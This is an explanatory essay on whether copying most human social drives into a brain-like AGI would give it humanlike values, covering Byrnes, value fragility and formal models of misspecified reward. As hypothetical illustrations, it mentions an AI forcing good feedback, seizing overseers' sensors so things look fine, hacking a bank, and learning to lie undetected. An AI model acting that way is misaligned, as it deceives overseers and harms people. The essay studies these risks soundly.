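# Whether a nearly complete copy of human social drives yields nearly human values

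## How innate drives become values, and how a copy of them can be wrong

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI that could do all the intellectual work that people do. Alignment is the problem of making an AGI want what its designers meant it to want. One approach to alignment starts from the observation that people generally care about one another, at least partly because of innate drives, which are brain circuits, built by genes, that issue reward or punishment signals. Some of these are social drives, which other people trigger, such as the one behind sympathy. If engineers could work out how the social drives operate, they might build something similar into an AI.

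Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked on this idea for years. He has in mind a "brain-like AGI", a system that would learn by algorithms like the brain's, under a reward function that its programmers write. Nobody has built one. Today's large language models differ in that they get most of their abilities from imitating human text. If they lead to general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain will have little to offer AI safety, according to an essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk.

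### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner, called an agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its algorithm then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run. The computer scientist Brad Knox gives two simple examples in his lecture slides. An agent that has to cross a grid to a goal loses a point with every move, so it learns a short route. An agent that plays a board game gets 1 for the winning move and 0 for every other move, so it has to learn which earlier positions tend to lead to a win.

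The reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each situation brings, is a very small part of the program but has an enormous influence on the result. Byrnes's example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. With +1 for winning and –1 for losing, it gets steadily better at winning. If the two numbers are swapped, the same learning algorithm makes it an expert at losing. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he imagines setting the reward permanently to zero in a related program, MuZero. It would then act at random forever, and would not start to care about justice on its own.

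### The learning part and the steering part

Byrnes thinks the brain also runs a form of reinforcement learning. He acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute this, but suspects that much of the dispute is about how broadly to define the term. *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. Its output is useless at the start of life, and it acquires its skills from experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes directly specify its circuits, which produce responses such as goosebumps in the cold, fear at the edge of a cliff, and reward for food when the body needs it. This subsystem contains the innate drives, and their reward signals shape what the Learning Subsystem learns.

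On this account, squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning machinery. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to pursue social standing because their steering parts reward different things.

Byrnes traces every motive, including the love of justice, back to the steering part, rather than putting noble motives in the cortex and base ones below it. His scheme resembles the old story of a "lizard brain" underneath a newer, rational one, but he calls that story rubbish. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple forms of both parts.

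Genes can build a detector for a dark shape expanding overhead and connect it to a mouse's running-away circuit, but they cannot do the same for debt or popularity, because those concepts form during a person's life, in neurons that the genome could not specify in advance. Yet such concepts do move people, which needs explaining. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics stings because it seems to imply that he is stupid. Some hardwired circuit must have reacted, though it contains no representation of Rita or of politics.

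His answer is a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one monitors activity in the learning part, predicts a particular reaction of the steering part, such as a cringe, and adjusts when its prediction is wrong. In time, a thought alone can trigger a reaction that at first only a sight or a blow could produce, which is how a person can feel bad about a friend's suffering in another country. The Asterisk essay cites studies of mice, songbirds and fruit flies as support for the general scheme, but calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

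### From a drive to a value

Eating cake is a simple example of how an innate drive becomes a value. When a hungry person first tries prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake and Byrnes's favourite, circuits in the steering part respond to energy-dense food in an underfed body and issue reward. The learning part then credits the reward to whatever concept was active immediately before it, here the idea of that cake. The idea becomes attractive in itself, and the person will make plans to get more, such as dropping hints to family before a birthday.

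The drive doesn't refer to cakes or birthdays. Another person with the same drive, raised a thousand miles away, would have come to long for a different dish.

The 2026 post *social agency*, on an effective altruism forum, uses Byrnes's cake example to illustrate a view it rejects, that low-level reflexes grow into rules of thumb and then into a general ability to plan. The post is objecting to Byrnes's supposed account of where planning comes from. The narrower point that matters for copying is that reward can make a learned idea attractive for its own sake.

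Values here are the things an agent has come to want for their own sake after its drives have shaped its learning. Byrnes guesses that humans have dozens of innate drives, most of them hard to put into words. Values are far more numerous and involve concepts a person has learned, such as world peace, a nap, or the good opinion of a certain colleague. According to *Social drives 1* (2025), moral principles arise in much the same way. A person considers various thoughts, finds that some seem right and others repugnant, and gradually settles on a principle such as preventing the suffering of any sentient being. Much of that attraction and repugnance comes from social drives.

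Even after values form, they still depend on the drives, because the brain keeps learning and a desire that no longer predicts reward will fade. Byrnes describes this process in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) as a kind of sculpting, in which learning makes an agent's motives match its reward function more and more closely. If the copied reward function contained a mistake, the agent's motives would reflect more of it as the agent kept learning, and good early habits might not last. For example, if human feedback counts as reward, a capable agent may find that it can force people to give good feedback.

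### The proposal, and why the copy will be incomplete

Byrnes proposes to reverse-engineer the human social drives, edit them, and install the result in a brain-like AGI. Combined with a suitable upbringing, these drives should produce prosocial values, such as wanting to help others or at least to avoid harming them. The designers would base their confidence on understanding the process that produces these values, and would not need to spell the values out.

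Programmers would have to include social drives on purpose, since an AGI could probably manage without them. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understood science, language and other people, and carried out elaborate plans. They could answer questions about honour and justice correctly but had no motive to act on the answers. A developer in a hurry could therefore leave out the social drives, put in some curiosity and an interest in human language, and still build a highly capable AGI.

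The choice of which human social drives to copy matters because some would be undesirable in an AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes would keep what he calls Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant, and Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to be well thought of by people one likes or admires. He would drop the counterparts that make people enjoy an enemy's pain and pick fights. He also warns against assuming that the same drives will produce the same behaviour in a machine, which would not grow up in a human body or at human speed.

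He does not expect the copy to be complete. He suggests that researchers might more realistically hope to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that is responsible for 80 per cent of human social intuitions and behaviour. He is drawing on the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a small share of causes accounts for most of the effects. The figures are illustrative, and no one has measured them. There is some reason to think a complete copy would have to reproduce a great deal, because a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, cited in the Asterisk essay, found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem.

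The 80 per cent is a share of intuitions and behaviours that differ greatly in importance. The remaining fifth might consist of blushing and small talk, or it might equally include whatever stops people from killing someone who is in their way.

An incomplete copy also changes how designers can argue that an AGI is safe. If the AGI resembled humans in every respect, they could predict its behavior from how people behave. If it differs, they need a theory that explains how drives and experience combine to form moral motives well enough to predict the effect of each difference, but no such theory exists yet.

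Many neuroscientists would draw the line between learning and steering somewhere else. Byrnes counts among his likely allies the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who has endorsed a cortex that learns from scratch, and Jeff Hawkins, who holds a similar two-part view. George Ellis and Mark Solms come close to it in their book *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*. Byrnes expects disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, among them Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, and from cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum, who would probably say that the cortex comes with specialised content. He replies that the cortex in his model is no blank slate either, since genes set its learning rules and its wiring plan. But if some of what makes people decent is innate structure in the cortex, a perfect copy of the hypothalamus and brainstem would still lack it, and the engineers might not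 know that anything was missing.

### Four copying errors

A little notation helps to keep the possible mistakes apart. Suppose that the total reward in a situation *s* is a weighted sum over the drives:

R(*s*) = w₁d₁(*s*) + w₂d₂(*s*) + w₃d₃(*s*) + …

Here d₁(*s*) is how strongly the situation triggers the first drive, and the weight w₁ is how much reward that drive then produces. Each weight is positive in a correct copy, and a drive that punishes has a negative d.

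An omission is a missing drive, one with a weight of zero. Byrnes's sociopathic acquaintances are a rough human example, since he thinks they had some social drives and lacked others.

Misweighting leaves the drive in place but makes it too strong or too weak. Ordinary people often differ in how strong their drives are. When a friend is in distress, one person can't think about anything else until it stops, while another feels sorry and then returns to what they were doing.

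In mistargeting, d has the right weight but the wrong trigger, so it responds to the wrong beings or situations. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object nearby and afterwards follows it around. The object is almost always its mother. If she is absent, the gosling can mistarget a boot or a box, following it as devotedly as it would have followed her.

A sign error makes the weight negative, so the drive rewards what it should punish. The pleasure people take in a rival's humiliation gives an idea of how this would feel. In people, that pleasure is a separate drive and mostly limited to enemies, but a faulty copy of sympathy could extend it to everyone. Swapping AlphaZero's values for a win and a loss would be the same mistake in a harmless setting.

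All four are departures from the drives the designers intended, which may differ from human drives. Deliberately leaving out the enjoyment of an enemy's pain is therefore an edit rather than an omission.

The formula is also simpler than any brain, because real drives interact. One group of hypothalamic neurons responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding, and lowering sensitivity to pain. An engineer who left out that group would omit one drive and give another the wrong weight. Social drives may interact in similar ways, and Byrnes allows that it could be impossible to separate some of the kind ones from some of the unkind ones.

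### From a wrong drive to a wrong act

How much harm an error does depends on two steps that are easy to confuse. The first, from drives to values, determines how much a given mistake in the reward function changes what the agent comes to want. Byrnes gives a small example of why this is hard to predict. A programmer who wants an honest AI might give it a negative reward for lying. But the reward function can respond only to lies that are detected, so in practice it punishes getting caught. With the same reward function, one agent might learn to value honesty and another might learn to lie well.

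The second step is from values to conduct. How differently an agent with somewhat different values behaves depends heavily on what it is able to do. Byrnes imagines an AI whose one innate drive is to increase the balance of a certain bank account. While it is not very clever, it earns money by the methods its owners intended, and they are delighted. Once it is competent enough to borrow recklessly or break into the bank's computers, it does so, although its values have not changed. Similarly, a sociopath who treats people well in order to win allies does so only as long as the allies are useful.

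An error can shrink or grow at either step. It may shrink because other drives support the same value as the damaged one, or because circumstances leave the agent no way to benefit from acting on a bad value. The harm stays in proportion to the mistake only if neither step greatly enlarges the error, or if the other step happens to offset the increase.

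## The argument that one missing value can ruin the rest

The best-known reason to fear an incomplete copy is the fragility of value, a claim Eliezer Yudkowsky made in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to write at length about alignment, claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality.

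He thought a good future need not look human. It might well be a galaxy of strange beings who traded goods he could not imagine, and he would welcome that. But if human values were not passed on intact, he expected something so dull and pointless that nobody would mourn its loss.

### Minds with one thing missing

Yudkowsky argues mainly through thought experiments. In one, he imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the dislike of repetition. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Each replay might be wonderful by human standards, but nothing else would ever happen.

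Yudkowsky imagines another mind that knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It gives itself the feeling of having made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of these things. He also imagines the reverse, an agent with every human value except the value of conscious experience. It makes real discoveries but doesn't enjoy them, because it isn't conscious. He admits he does not know whether such an agent is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

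Yudkowsky concludes that losing any one of several parts of human value would make the future worthless. He does not say this of every part, so his claim allows for harmless omissions. A popular comparison with phone numbers drops that qualification, because every digit of a phone number is essential. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value*, a reference entry on a website for alignment research, points out that dialling nine of a friend's ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90 per cent like the friend.

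He once drew up a shortlist of the essentials, though he called the exercise "a fool's errand". The top three were sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and he thought that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future. He added that if an alien species had evolved just these few qualities, humans might want to be friends with it. The alien example is encouraging for anyone planning a partial copy, since it suggests that getting a few things right could make up for many differences elsewhere.

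Yudkowsky argues that greater intelligence alone would not lead a mind to correct a gap in its values, because an agent can only judge its goals by its own standards. A superintelligent mind that lacked boredom could examine its plan for endless repetition and find nothing wrong. It might know that humans would object, but it would have no reason to care.

### Whether boredom would appear anyway

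Boredom looks like a poor example, because one can argue that any capable agent would develop it. A learning agent has to divide its time between exploiting the best option it knows and exploring for a better one. If it never explored, it would get stuck with whatever it found first. Boredom presumably evolved in humans because it pushed them to explore, so other minds should need it too.

Yudkowsky replies that exploring and enjoying novelty are different things. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would put a lot of resources into looking for better ways to gather material and make paperclips. As improvements became harder to find, it would search less and produce more, until it was just repeating the best method it had found. It would explore only as a means to making paperclips, whereas humans want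 a steady supply of novelty for its own sake.

One critic answered that this only works for an AI without rivals, because minds that compete in a world they keep changing would never run out of things to learn. He pointed out that spiders, sea urchins and perhaps alligators put up with extreme monotony, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it, and that the animals that suffer tend to live long and depend on learning. The comparison is rough, since he judged an animal's tolerance of boredom largely by how little it moved. Even if competition kept an agent exploring forever, the agent would have a reason to explore only what helped it compete. It might keep studying new weapons, for example, without ever wanting to hear new music.

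Human boredom also responds only to certain kinds of repetition. People do not tire of breathing, but they would tire of playing one level of a video game for eternity, and slightly changing the colour of the pixels each time would not help much. Yudkowsky imagines aliens for whom it would help. They get bored as strongly as humans do but define sameness more narrowly, which counts as mistargeting in the vocabulary of copying errors. Most of their civilisation would therefore strike a human visitor as the same thing again and again.

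Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that his version of boredom was the general human one. Many people play the same racing game thousands of times and still enjoy it, and they might not want the ever more complex entertainments he would design for them. If these readers are right, boredom can vary a fair amount and still be acceptable to humans.

### Different minds, different values, different futures

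The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two claims that people often treat as one when they say that value is fragile. Both concern an agent's "values on reflection", roughly the values it would endorse after thinking carefully and resolving its inner conflicts.

One claim, about how values form, is that two agents whose psychology differs slightly will end up with at least somewhat different values on reflection. Carlsmith reserves the name "value fragility" for the other claim, which is about what those values then lead to. Suppose agents A and B have slightly different values on reflection, and A's values shape the future under very intense optimisation, a relentless search for whatever scores highest. According to value fragility, B will find the result nearly worthless. In symbols, if V_B(*F*) is how good a future *F* is by B's values, and *F*_A and *F*_B are the futures that A and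 B would each choose, then V_B(*F*_A) is a tiny fraction of V_B(*F*_B).

It takes both claims to get from a small difference in someone's make-up to a ruined future, and either could be true without the other. People with different temperaments might all reason their way to the same values, in which case it wouldn't matter how bad a remaining difference would have been. Or they might disagree forever and still find one another's ideal futures very pleasant.

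Yudkowsky's thought experiments support only the claim about futures. Each starts with a finished set of values with one missing. An engineer who leaves out an innate drive makes a mistake before the values form, and the thought experiments do not address whether upbringing, other drives and reflection would supply the missing value or leave the set even less complete.

Carlsmith's best guess is that small variations on a single person would often arrive at the same values. He also gives examples where value fragility fails. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be fully satisfied by a paperclip maximiser. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering has little to fear from a universe of paperclips, which would contain no suffering. An agent that cares somewhat about how things go by other agents' values might leave them a future worth having, even if its other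 goals were strange.

He also thinks the intensity of the optimisation matters a great deal. Modest efforts to satisfy two similar sets of values tend to produce similar behaviour, but searching for the very best outcome among vastly more possibilities than anyone has considered may lead to different behaviour.

Yudkowsky's argument also seems to condemn futures that some humans want. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith mentions friends who would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of perfect experiences inside a machine. These friends have human brains and presumably a full set of human drives. They might change their minds on reflection, but nobody has shown that they would. Carlsmith himself expects that a great many humans, if given control of the future, would create a much better one than a future full of paperclips. If he is right, either slightly different values are less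 dangerous than the argument implies, or humans share something that protects them from the danger. The difference matters to anyone planning to copy part of a human, because the copy could lack that protection.

### Faces without noses

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made the most direct objection to Yudkowsky's choice of examples. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk, she argues that his examples show only that value does not survive having components "moved to zero", which reveals little about the effect of smaller errors. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet machine-learning systems trained on photographs practically always produce faces with noses. She remembers one generated face covered in neon green goo, but guesses that developers could make such failures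 very rare.

In her view, a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She suspects that writing values down was closer to how people expected to build AI in 2009, before deep learning showed how much a system could learn from data. She also has trouble thinking of a slight error that would be catastrophic. She doesn't see why it would be a disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or valued satisfaction a little more relative to joy. Humans presumably already differ from one another in such ways.

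Yudkowsky has sometimes made the broader claim that Grace finds unsupported. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if one began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result "falls off rapidly". Yudkowsky's aliens with the narrow idea of sameness are an example of such an error, since none of their values is missing entirely. But one example does not show that most small errors do as much damage, and Carlsmith has not yet seen a rigorous justification for the general claim.

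Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree with Grace that if an AI's valuation of every possible situation is only slightly off, acting on it will lose only a little value. But they expect a different kind of error, in which the AI values ordinary situations almost perfectly and a few unusual ones completely wrongly.

The main example is an AI that learns from human judgements and then takes control of the sensors its overseers rely on, so that everything looks fine to them when it isn't. In everyday life, "things are going well" and "things look to people as if they are going well" nearly always coincide, so an AI could learn the second and seem to have learned the first. The error would be tiny when averaged over ordinary cases, but a capable AI might seek out the cases where the two differ.

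They also think the comparison with faces proves less than it seems to. An image generator produces more examples of what it has already seen, but an AI meant to outdo humans has no superhuman examples to imitate. The obvious alternative is to search for whatever scores highest on some measure. When researchers do this with a face-recognition network, the highest-scoring image doesn't look like a face at all.

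In the discussion that followed, one of Grace's defenders replied that nobody has to use a network that way. Modern image generators already do a good deal of optimising, and their faces still look human. The same person acknowledged, though, that in planning systems built on similar principles, pushing harder for a high score makes the plans increasingly unrealistic. Plans are also harder to check than faces. Almost anyone can tell at a glance that a face has no nose, while experienced people often disagree about whether a long-term plan is good.

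Yudkowsky no longer relies heavily on the old argument. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* quotes a recent comment in which Yudkowsky says that present methods are too crude to produce such a close miss. He expects goals that seem roughly right in training but lead to very different results outside it, rather than an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not music or freedom.

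By contrast, a partial copy of the human drives would be an attempt at human values that might well narrowly miss them. The 2009 argument therefore applies more naturally to Byrnes's proposal than to the systems Yudkowsky now worries about most.

### Drawing the drives from memory

Grace's reply depends on an AI learning its values from plentiful data, but programmers would write the reward function of a brain-like AGI, using whatever neuroscientists had learned about the brain. Any drive that nobody had discovered would be missing from the code and have exactly zero weight in the total reward, which makes this case a lot like the child's drawing.

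In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes that a comprehensive model of human emotions and moods would help to connect the copied drives to the right feelings, but that researchers have only "bits and pieces" of one. He does not know how to get the rest anytime soon, or whether those pieces would be enough. He calls his own account of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward a sketch.

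The omissions might also be hard to anticipate. Byrnes describes himself as unusually scrupulous about honesty and keen to share whatever he has figured out. He suspects these traits grew out of some kind of "cross-talk" between Approval Reward and an innate dislike of confusion, which is not a social drive, though he does not fully understand how the two interact. He says that if he had known all about AI and nothing about humans, he would never have proposed such a convoluted way to make a machine honest. Engineers who copied only the drives they recognised as social might lose this sort of honesty without realising they had left anything out.

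Still, part of the copy would be learned from data, like the faces in Grace's example. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI watch many videos of people and form its own concepts of human emotions. Programmers would then look for those concepts inside the system, label them and connect the hand-written drives to them. The concepts could be very accurate, which would help the drives respond to the right things. But accurate concepts would not make up for a missing drive, as Byrnes's sociopathic acquaintances show.

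Yudkowsky's shortlist suggests which gaps are likely. Boredom is probably the least likely of the three to be missing, because developers have a practical reason to reward curiosity, which helps an AI learn. They would have to define novelty, however, and a careless definition could produce something like the aliens who are satisfied by a new shade of pixel. Developers have no such practical reason to reward sympathy. To cover consciousness, which is not itself a drive, a copy would need to make the AGI care whether other beings have experiences and what those experiences are like. In humans, that concern presumably owes a lot to sympathy.

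None of this shows that omitting a drive would be as bad as omitting a value, and a child who forgets to draw the nose can add it when someone points it out. But Grace's best argument against worrying about omissions was that modern AI systems rarely make them, and that argument is much weaker for a reward function pieced together from incomplete neuroscience.

### Whether kindness is too accidental to copy

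Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a related worry about kindness. He thinks human kindness depends on accidents of evolution and that a different mind would be unlikely to arrive at it. Kind ancestors presumably had more children because kindness made it easier to form alliances. But there are other ways to get allies, such as building a reputation for honesty or having a mind that others can easily read.

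Even a mind that came to care about its partners' goals could do so in many different ways. Soares asks how much of another's goals it would adopt, how long its patience would last, how it would protect itself against fakers and which kinds of cheating it would notice. Humans have particular answers to these questions, and he expects that a mind with very different answers would not strike humans as nice.

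Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with an onlooker who winces when someone else drops a rock on their own toe. They guess that early humans needed to predict one another, which is difficult because brains are complicated. But each had a brain similar enough to the others' to use as a model, and could predict them by pretending to be them. The pretence was never fully separate from the person's own feelings, so imagining another's pain hurt a little.

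An AI trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors, cannot take this shortcut in the same way. It does not start with a humanlike brain or body. The supplement compares expecting empathy from it to expecting a robot arm to be soft and full of blood because human arms are.

The authors say that the real story is probably more complicated than this. They also give culture a large role, and argue that the Christian belief in the equality of souls before God helped end slavery. They would like to think that humanity would have come to value everyone equally without that belief, but they doubt that history supports this.

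A researcher sympathetic to the idea that AIs could learn humanlike values replied to Soares that how kindness evolved matters much less once human brains are available to study. Evolution gave those brains the machinery for kindness, but the machinery is what makes people kind today, and engineers should not need DNA, slow neurons or a shortage of calories to reproduce it. If empathy turns out to depend on using the same circuits to model oneself and others, engineers will know one thing they need to build. Byrnes gave Soares a similar answer. He agreed that it would be a bad idea to put AIs through an imitation of evolution and hope that they came out kind, but he wants to understand the innate drives and adapt them, which does not require repeating their history.

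This seems a good answer to the worry about accidents. Robot arms have no blood because their designers had no use for it, and a designer who wanted it could at least try to add it. The number of details is a harder problem. If the settings for patience or for detecting fakers are products of chance, engineers cannot derive them from general principles and would have to find them in the brain one by one. They would also have to decide what to do about culture, which is not part of the drives.

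Soares also worries that even a copy that starts out kind could lose its kindness. It might notice that its kindness responds only to people it can see. A human who noticed this might decide that distant strangers matter too, but the AI could resolve the inconsistency by getting rid of its kindness altogether. The researcher who replied to him thought this unlikely in an agent that already valued altruism and approved of valuing it, because such an agent would avoid any change it expected to destroy its altruism. The risky period would come earlier, when the agent had begun to care about others but did not yet see that as part of who it was. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward makes people take pride in being kind, so a copy with sympathy but no Approval Reward might be especially likely to reason its way out of kindness.

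## When an error in the goals costs a little and when it costs everything

Thought experiments about minds with one value missing can make a disaster vivid without identifying the conditions that produce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) looked for those conditions in a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, a robot acts on behalf of a person who cares about L features of the world, called attributes. Because nobody can write down everything that matters, the robot's goal covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.

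### An agent with part of the list

A state of the world, *s*, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. The person's utility, U(*s*), rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a floor, bᵢ, below which it can't fall. The robot's goal, Ũ, rises with each of the J attributes it covers and doesn't depend on the rest. The robot changes the world gradually and keeps raising Ũ towards its highest possible level.

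By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state *s*\*, every omitted attribute k is at its floor (*s*\*ₖ = bₖ). If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in its goal. That would raise Ũ, so the state would not be final.

A floor might be tolerable, but Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For a given utility level u, a state is acceptable if it is possible and U(*s*) ≥ u. The theorem requires the acceptable states to form a compact set for every u, however low. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. In that case, whichever J attributes the goal covers, utility eventually falls to u or below, provided that the floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set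 is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete goal that the robot could pursue to the limit while utility kept returning to u or above.

The proof uses the same trade as before. One of the acceptable states must have the highest Ũ. From there, the robot can take a little more from an omitted attribute and use it to increase one in its goal. The new state has a higher Ũ than every acceptable state, so it can't be acceptable. A robot that keeps raising Ũ will therefore end up in unacceptable states.

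Given some technical conditions, compactness holds if each attribute yields less and less extra utility per unit of resources as it grows, with the extra utility shrinking towards zero. Much of what people want probably has diminishing returns like this.

The theorem still depends on strong assumptions. The floors must be low, the robot must never stop optimising, and its goal must stay fixed. An example in the same paper shows how much the floors matter. The operator of a website cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can't total more than 100. When the ranking algorithm optimises only revenue and engagement, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it began. But if no attribute can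 drop below zero, the damage is limited. The best possible state has 5 of everything, for a total of 20. An algorithm that maximised the sum of the first two would end with about 7.1 of each and a total of 14.1, or 71 per cent of the best, which is a substantial loss but far from a total one.

### Four goods and one budget

An invented example makes it possible to compare a missing value with a weak one. An agent divides a budget of 1 among four goods, in amounts x₁ to x₄, so as to maximise

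w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + w₃ log x₃ + w₄ log x₄.

The logarithm gives each good diminishing returns, so going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much as going from 10 to 20. The agent does best by giving each good a share of the budget equal to its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

Suppose that true value is the geometric mean of the four goods, (x₁x₂x₃x₄)^¼. An agent that weights the goods equally spends a quarter of its budget on each, which is the best split. If it gives the fourth good a weight of w instead of 1, it achieves 4w^¼/(3 + w) of the best value. The last column of the table shows the fraction it would achieve if true value were instead the sum of the goods' square roots.

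| Weight on the fourth good | Its share of the budget | Value left (geometric mean) | Value left (sum of square roots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 73% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 0.33% | 42% | 89% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 87% |

In this example, halving the weight reduces the value by only 4 per cent, and even a hundredfold cut leaves 42 per cent of it, but setting the weight to zero leaves none. This supports Grace's complaint that examples of values "moved to zero" reveal little about smaller errors.

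The result depends on whether the goods can replace one another. A geometric mean is zero if any good is zero, so no amount of friendship could make up for having no food. With a sum of square roots, more of the other three goods partly makes up for a missing fourth, so leaving it out entirely lowers the total by only 13 per cent.

The harm from an error also depends on whether the agent's own goal has diminishing returns. Suppose that its goal is the sum 1.01x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄. Each unit of the budget then adds slightly more to the sum if it goes to x₁, so the agent spends everything there. This 1 per cent error in one weight reduces the geometric mean to zero and the sum of square roots to half its best value.

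Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a more general result of this kind. Their agent cares about every attribute that people care about, but may trade them off differently. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. They prove that some agent of this type will drive the true value down to η or less if and only if some state on that frontier has a true value of η or less. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. Depending on how it weighs them, it might serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction completely. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce such an agent.

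The agent with the 1 per cent error also does much less damage if it stops short of its favourite allocation. If it starts from an even split and moves a fifth of the way there, the geometric mean is still 95 per cent of its best value. That figure falls to 75 per cent halfway there, 25 per cent nine-tenths of the way there, and about 4 per cent when the agent has gone 99 per cent of the way.

In this example the weights belong to finished values, while a copying error affects the drives that produce them. But diminishing returns matter for drives too. Hunger mostly stops making food rewarding once the body has had enough. In a reward function that adds up the drives, engineers would have to copy how each drive levels off as well as how strong it is. If they copied only the strength, an AGI might never stop putting resources into satisfying one drive.

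### Small changes in reward and large changes in behaviour

The sudden jump to a single good is an example of a general pattern in reinforcement learning. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) compares agents with slightly different reward functions. Suppose the functions never differ by more than δ, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous one's. The highest total reward available then changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ if γ is 0.99. The change in the agent's behaviour is not limited by δ in this way, because when two actions are tied for best, a tiny change in reward can break the tie and switch the agent completely from one to the other.

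Xu shows that entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied, makes behaviour change smoothly again. But it also makes the agent do slightly worse by its own reward function.

But a jump in behaviour need not do much harm. By the same reasoning, an agent that perfectly optimises the slightly wrong reward loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ), as measured by the right one. If true value in the budget example were a plain sum with equal weights, the agent's shift towards x₁ would do no harm, because any split would be equally good. The disaster occurs because a plain sum and a geometric mean differ so much for lopsided splits. Near an even split, the sum is almost exactly four times the geometric mean, so anyone who tested the agent only there would conclude that its goal was nearly perfect.

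This fits Jenner and Treutlein's view that a goal that is badly wrong in a few places is more dangerous than one that is slightly wrong everywhere. Cross and colleagues show how hard such a goal can be to detect. They take the true value function and add a very thin spike at the worst possible state, so that this state scores highest. If the spike is thin enough, the two functions disagree rarely enough to meet any standard short of perfect agreement. In a smaller example, an AI controls two railway switches and agrees with people about three of the four settings, but gives its highest rating to the one that makes the trains collide. Cross and colleagues call their spike unnatural and expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people, but their proof doesn't show how likely a catastrophic one is.

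### Mistaking a means for an end

A more natural mistake is to reward a step towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study an agent that moves among three states. It spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Occasionally it can move to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1, and from there to the goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. With the right reward function, it goes straight on to the goal.

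Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait in the common state averages 100 steps. A full round then takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or roughly 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designers give the intermediate state a reward of 1 because reaching it is a sign of progress. Under these mistaken rewards, a full round earns about 0.21 per step, whereas staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent stays there forever, and under the true rewards it gets –1 per step, the worst possible average.

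The theorem covers mistaken rewards of the form (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward of a state and V is its value, roughly the future reward expected from it. Even if β is tiny, the agent will get stuck in the intermediate state if M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

The proof applies only to this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and an agent can stay in states that are promising but unpleasant. They also acknowledge that real mistakes are unlikely to be such a neat mixture. The mistake is "slight" only compared with the prize. In the numbers above, the error of 2 is a tenth of the prize but about ten times what a well-behaved agent earns per step.

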